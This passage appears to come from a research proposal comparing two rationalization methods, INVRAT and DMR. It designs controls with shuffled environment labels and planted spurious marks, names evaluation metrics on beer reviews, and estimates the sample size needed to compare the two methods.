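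Two further controls would show whether each method's results come from its central idea. The first is to train INVRAT with randomly shuffled environment labels. If it does as well as with the real labels, the benefit doesn't come from invariance. The second is to train DMR without its matching losses.

The theory behind the two methods predicts different results for different kinds of spurious signal, so the test should include several:

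| Signal in the training data | INVRAT | DMR |
|---|---|---|
| An added mark matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other | Should leave the mark out | The teacher uses the mark, so matching shouldn't help |
| The mark matches 80% of the time in both | Shouldn't help | Shouldn't help |
| No added mark, but the generator starts with a planted code | Shouldn't help directly | Feature matching should help |

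If DMR also left out the mark in the first case, or INVRAT did so in the second, something other than the proposed mechanism would have to be the cause. Testing on the correlated beer reviews, with brands as environments, would then show whether the results extend to ordinary language.

For each method, the test should measure how often it selects the mark, its accuracy when the mark's link to the label is reversed, and its F1 for positive and negative reviews separately. Jacovi and Goldberg's check for codes, in which another network tries to guess the prediction from the mask alone, would cover cases that F1 misses.

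If two methods are each about 85% accurate, detecting a three-point difference between them would take roughly 2,200 test reviews per method, or fewer if both classify the same reviews. Comparing accuracy requires only labelled reviews, and the beer collection has more than enough.
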